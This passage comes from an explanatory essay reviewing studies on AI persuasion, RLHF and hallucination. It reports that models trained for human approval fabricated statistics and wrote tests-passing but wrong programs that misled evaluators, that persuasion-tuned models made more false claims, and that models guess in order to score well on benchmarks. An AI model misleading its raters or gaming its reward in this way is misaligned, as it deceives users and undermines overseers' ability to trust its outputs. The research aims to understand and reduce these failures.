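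Persuasion and accuracy rise together only in the row for computation, where training was otherwise the same. These figures don't show which rose faster, because a point of attitude change isn't comparable to a point of accuracy. But greater size did not make this group of models more persuasive by making them less truthful.

The last row shows that GPT-4o (March 2025 version) made more claims when instructed to use facts, and that a smaller share of them were accurate. With that instruction it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62 percent were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78 percent were accurate. The instruction to use facts therefore produced roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two otherwise. Listeners also heard many more true statements, and had little chance to check any of the claims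 during the conversation.

GPT-4.5 shows that a large commercial model can be less accurate than an older, smaller one. In the second experiment, more than 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and around 13 points more than for GPT-3.5. However, when instructed to use facts, GPT-4.5 was 56 percent accurate in that experiment and 72 percent accurate in the next. That 16-point difference is a reason to be cautious about its exact ranking.

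The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) carried out the study with several universities. Its *How do AI models persuade?* cautions that the findings do not imply that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones. One explanation it offers is that models make more errors as a side effect of making more claims, because a model that keeps adding facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and uses weaker material.

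Some evidence supports this explanation. When the researchers told the largest Llama to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.51 points, so this was a weak test. The researchers also compared all the conditions in each experiment and found that, for a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. We would expect this if people can't tell true claims from false ones during a conversation. False claims would then persuade about as well as true ones, and rewarding a model for changing minds would not train it to avoid them.

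The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, instruction and training used in each. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. The models made an average of 22.5 claims in each, and 30 percent of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent overall, even though no one had asked the models to lie.

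### Newer models and the same instruction

Facts help persuasion more in some models than in others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on seven newer models with 19,145 people in the United States. It covered two policies, a higher minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants, and measured the change in the share of people who took the model's side.

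Overall, telling the models to use facts did not make them more persuasive. In the second experiment, the instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. It also reduced the effect of GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, in the first experiment. These results come from two issues instead of 707, so they could depend on the subject. Still, they are evidence against a general law that AI persuades better when it uses more facts.

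Chen and colleagues had another model rate the conversations for ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with how much people were persuaded. The strongest association was with suggesting an action, such as signing a petition or calling a state representative, which GPT-5 did unusually often when it wasn't told to use facts. These suggestions may not be why it persuaded people, since a model might suggest action mainly to those it is already persuading.

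In the first experiment, the models also beat a real campaign advertisement on college fees, a short video of a person making the case. They raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for the video. Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of recent models to gains in general capability, but they didn't compare models that differ only in size. Grok was also the least persuasive model in both experiments, much as Grok-3 had been less persuasive than expected for its estimated scale.

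### Approval without correctness

Few developers train chatbots to change people's politics, but many train them to give answers that people rate highly, and a rater who misses an error rewards it. Preference training might therefore teach a model to give wrong answers that readers accept, a practical counterpart to the philosophical objection that approval is not truth.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference optimization. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. The question-answering model learned from a reward model trained on human judgments, either of such arguments or of chatbot answers in general. There were too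 few human judgments of programs to train the other model this way. The researchers had noticed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

People then judged answers from before and after this training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgments.

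| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. After the model was trained on judgments of arguments, people misjudged 58.5 percent of its answers. Random guessing would have produced fewer errors, because each question had only two options.

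The trained models made up evidence that looked more relevant, including statistics, and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, a program that passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests fooled its evaluator, while an earlier one that passed 58.3 percent had failed the first time the evaluator tested it. The evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

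In another comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This is strong evidence that the reward caused the problem, because the size of the models stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about how common the problem is, because the models were small, the time limits were tight, and the reward for programs was designed to imitate careless checking.

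Developers have since added much more training on tasks with checkable results, which resembles the version that misled people less. This training helps only where results can be checked. In Epoch AI's test, the models' write-ups were too flattering, and no program can check for that.

### From no answer to a wrong answer

A model can also mislead by answering when it should have declined. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied this in three model families, OpenAI's GPT (up to GPT-4), Meta's LLaMA and the openly developed BLOOM. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. The researchers sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning the model did not answer the question.

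Later models gave more correct answers. They also avoided questions much less often and gave more answers that sounded sensible but were wrong. Invented figures show how both can happen. Suppose two models each receive 100 questions:

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 60 |
| No answer | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong | 20 | 35 |

The later model can answer twice as many questions correctly, but it also gives 15 more wrong answers. Of the answers it gives, 37 percent are wrong, slightly less than the earlier model's 40 percent. But when it lacks the right answer, it now gives a wrong one 88 percent of the time, up from 29 percent. It is therefore much harder to know when to trust the later model, despite the large increase in correct answers.

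The models also made errors where people did not expect them. They could add very long numbers yet fail at "Add 3913 and 92", although some got it right when the question was written as a sum. People overlooked many of the errors on difficult questions, where they would most want a model's help.

The later models were larger and had also been trained to follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues found that models with this training avoided fewer questions than models without it. Among the trained models, the most powerful gave no fewer wrong answers than the others. The early models' avoidance was not a strength either, because "avoidant" answers included text that strayed from the question, which a model may produce without any sign that it lacks the answer.

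These models are now old, and current ones make few mistakes with simple sums. But part of the pattern remained for factual knowledge in 2025, when *AA-Omniscience* found that hallucination rates did not consistently fall as models got larger.

### Why guessing pays

A likely reason is that tests reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most prominent benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a question where a model has probability p of being right, it scores p points on average by guessing and none by declining, so guessing is better however small p is. Developers who choose among models by such scores will tend to choose the ones that guess.

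Suppose a model knows 60 of the answers on a 100-question test and has a 10 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines to answer those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, on average it scores 64 and makes 36 false statements. It would therefore rank higher on a leaderboard by guessing.

The remedy they propose is to subtract points for errors and tell the model how many. If an error costs k points, guessing is worthwhile only when

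p − (1 − p) × k > 0

which means that p must exceed k / (1 + k). With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. In the example, guessing would now gain 4 points and lose 108. Adding a separate test for false statements would do less, in their view, as long as the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

*AA-Omniscience* uses this kind of rule for its overall index. It subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining, so guessing raises a model's expected score only if the guess is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

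Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, as well as scoring, causes false answers, even when the training text contains no errors, because some facts follow no pattern. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other birthdays, so a model that has seen it once or never will often get it wrong if it has to name a date. Larger models recall more of these rare facts, as *Predictable Confabulations* found for scholarly references, but no model has seen all of them. How a model handles the rest depends on whether it can tell that it is guessing and whether its training rewarded it for saying so.

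A model is well calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence, about 70 percent are right. This does not require much knowledge. A model that knows no birthdays can be perfectly calibrated by declining to answer every time. Greater capability also does not guarantee that a model will stay calibrated. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but much less closely after post-training, which did not change the number of parameters.

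### Size or the training target?

The evidence that convincing errors come from what training rewards is stronger than the evidence that they come from model size. With the same chat training, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. When researchers or developers kept the size fixed and changed what they rewarded, persuasiveness and accuracy often diverged. The clearest case is Wen and colleagues' experiment, where models of the same size misled people much more when training rewarded approval than when it rewarded correctness. GPT-4o's loss of accuracy between August 2024 and March 2025 also fits this pattern, although only OpenAI knows what it changed.

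Scale still contributes to persuasiveness, because a model has to write coherently before anyone will believe it. A larger model is also more able to argue well for a falsehood, and a reward for approval can only reinforce such arguments if the model can produce them.

Greater accuracy may not reduce the number of errors that get past readers, either. That number depends on both how often the model is wrong and how often people accept its wrong answers:

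share of unnoticed errors = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers accepted

In Wen and colleagues' experiment with general preferences, people accepted 46.7 percent of wrong answers before training and 70.2 percent after. At those rates, a model would have to cut its errors by a third, for example from 30 percent of answers to 20, to keep the number of accepted wrong answers from rising. A more accurate model could therefore leave users with as many false beliefs as before.

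It is harder to say whether size alone makes people accept more wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues found that people often miss errors on difficult questions, and larger models attempt more of those. But the most advanced models they tested also had the most post-training. An experiment could separate the two effects by training small and large models on either ratings or checked answers, as in the test of Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, and showing people only the wrong answers. If size is the cause, people should accept more errors from the larger models under both kinds of training. If the training target is the cause, acceptance should differ widely between the two kinds of training even for the smallest models, as it did at 7 billion parameters.
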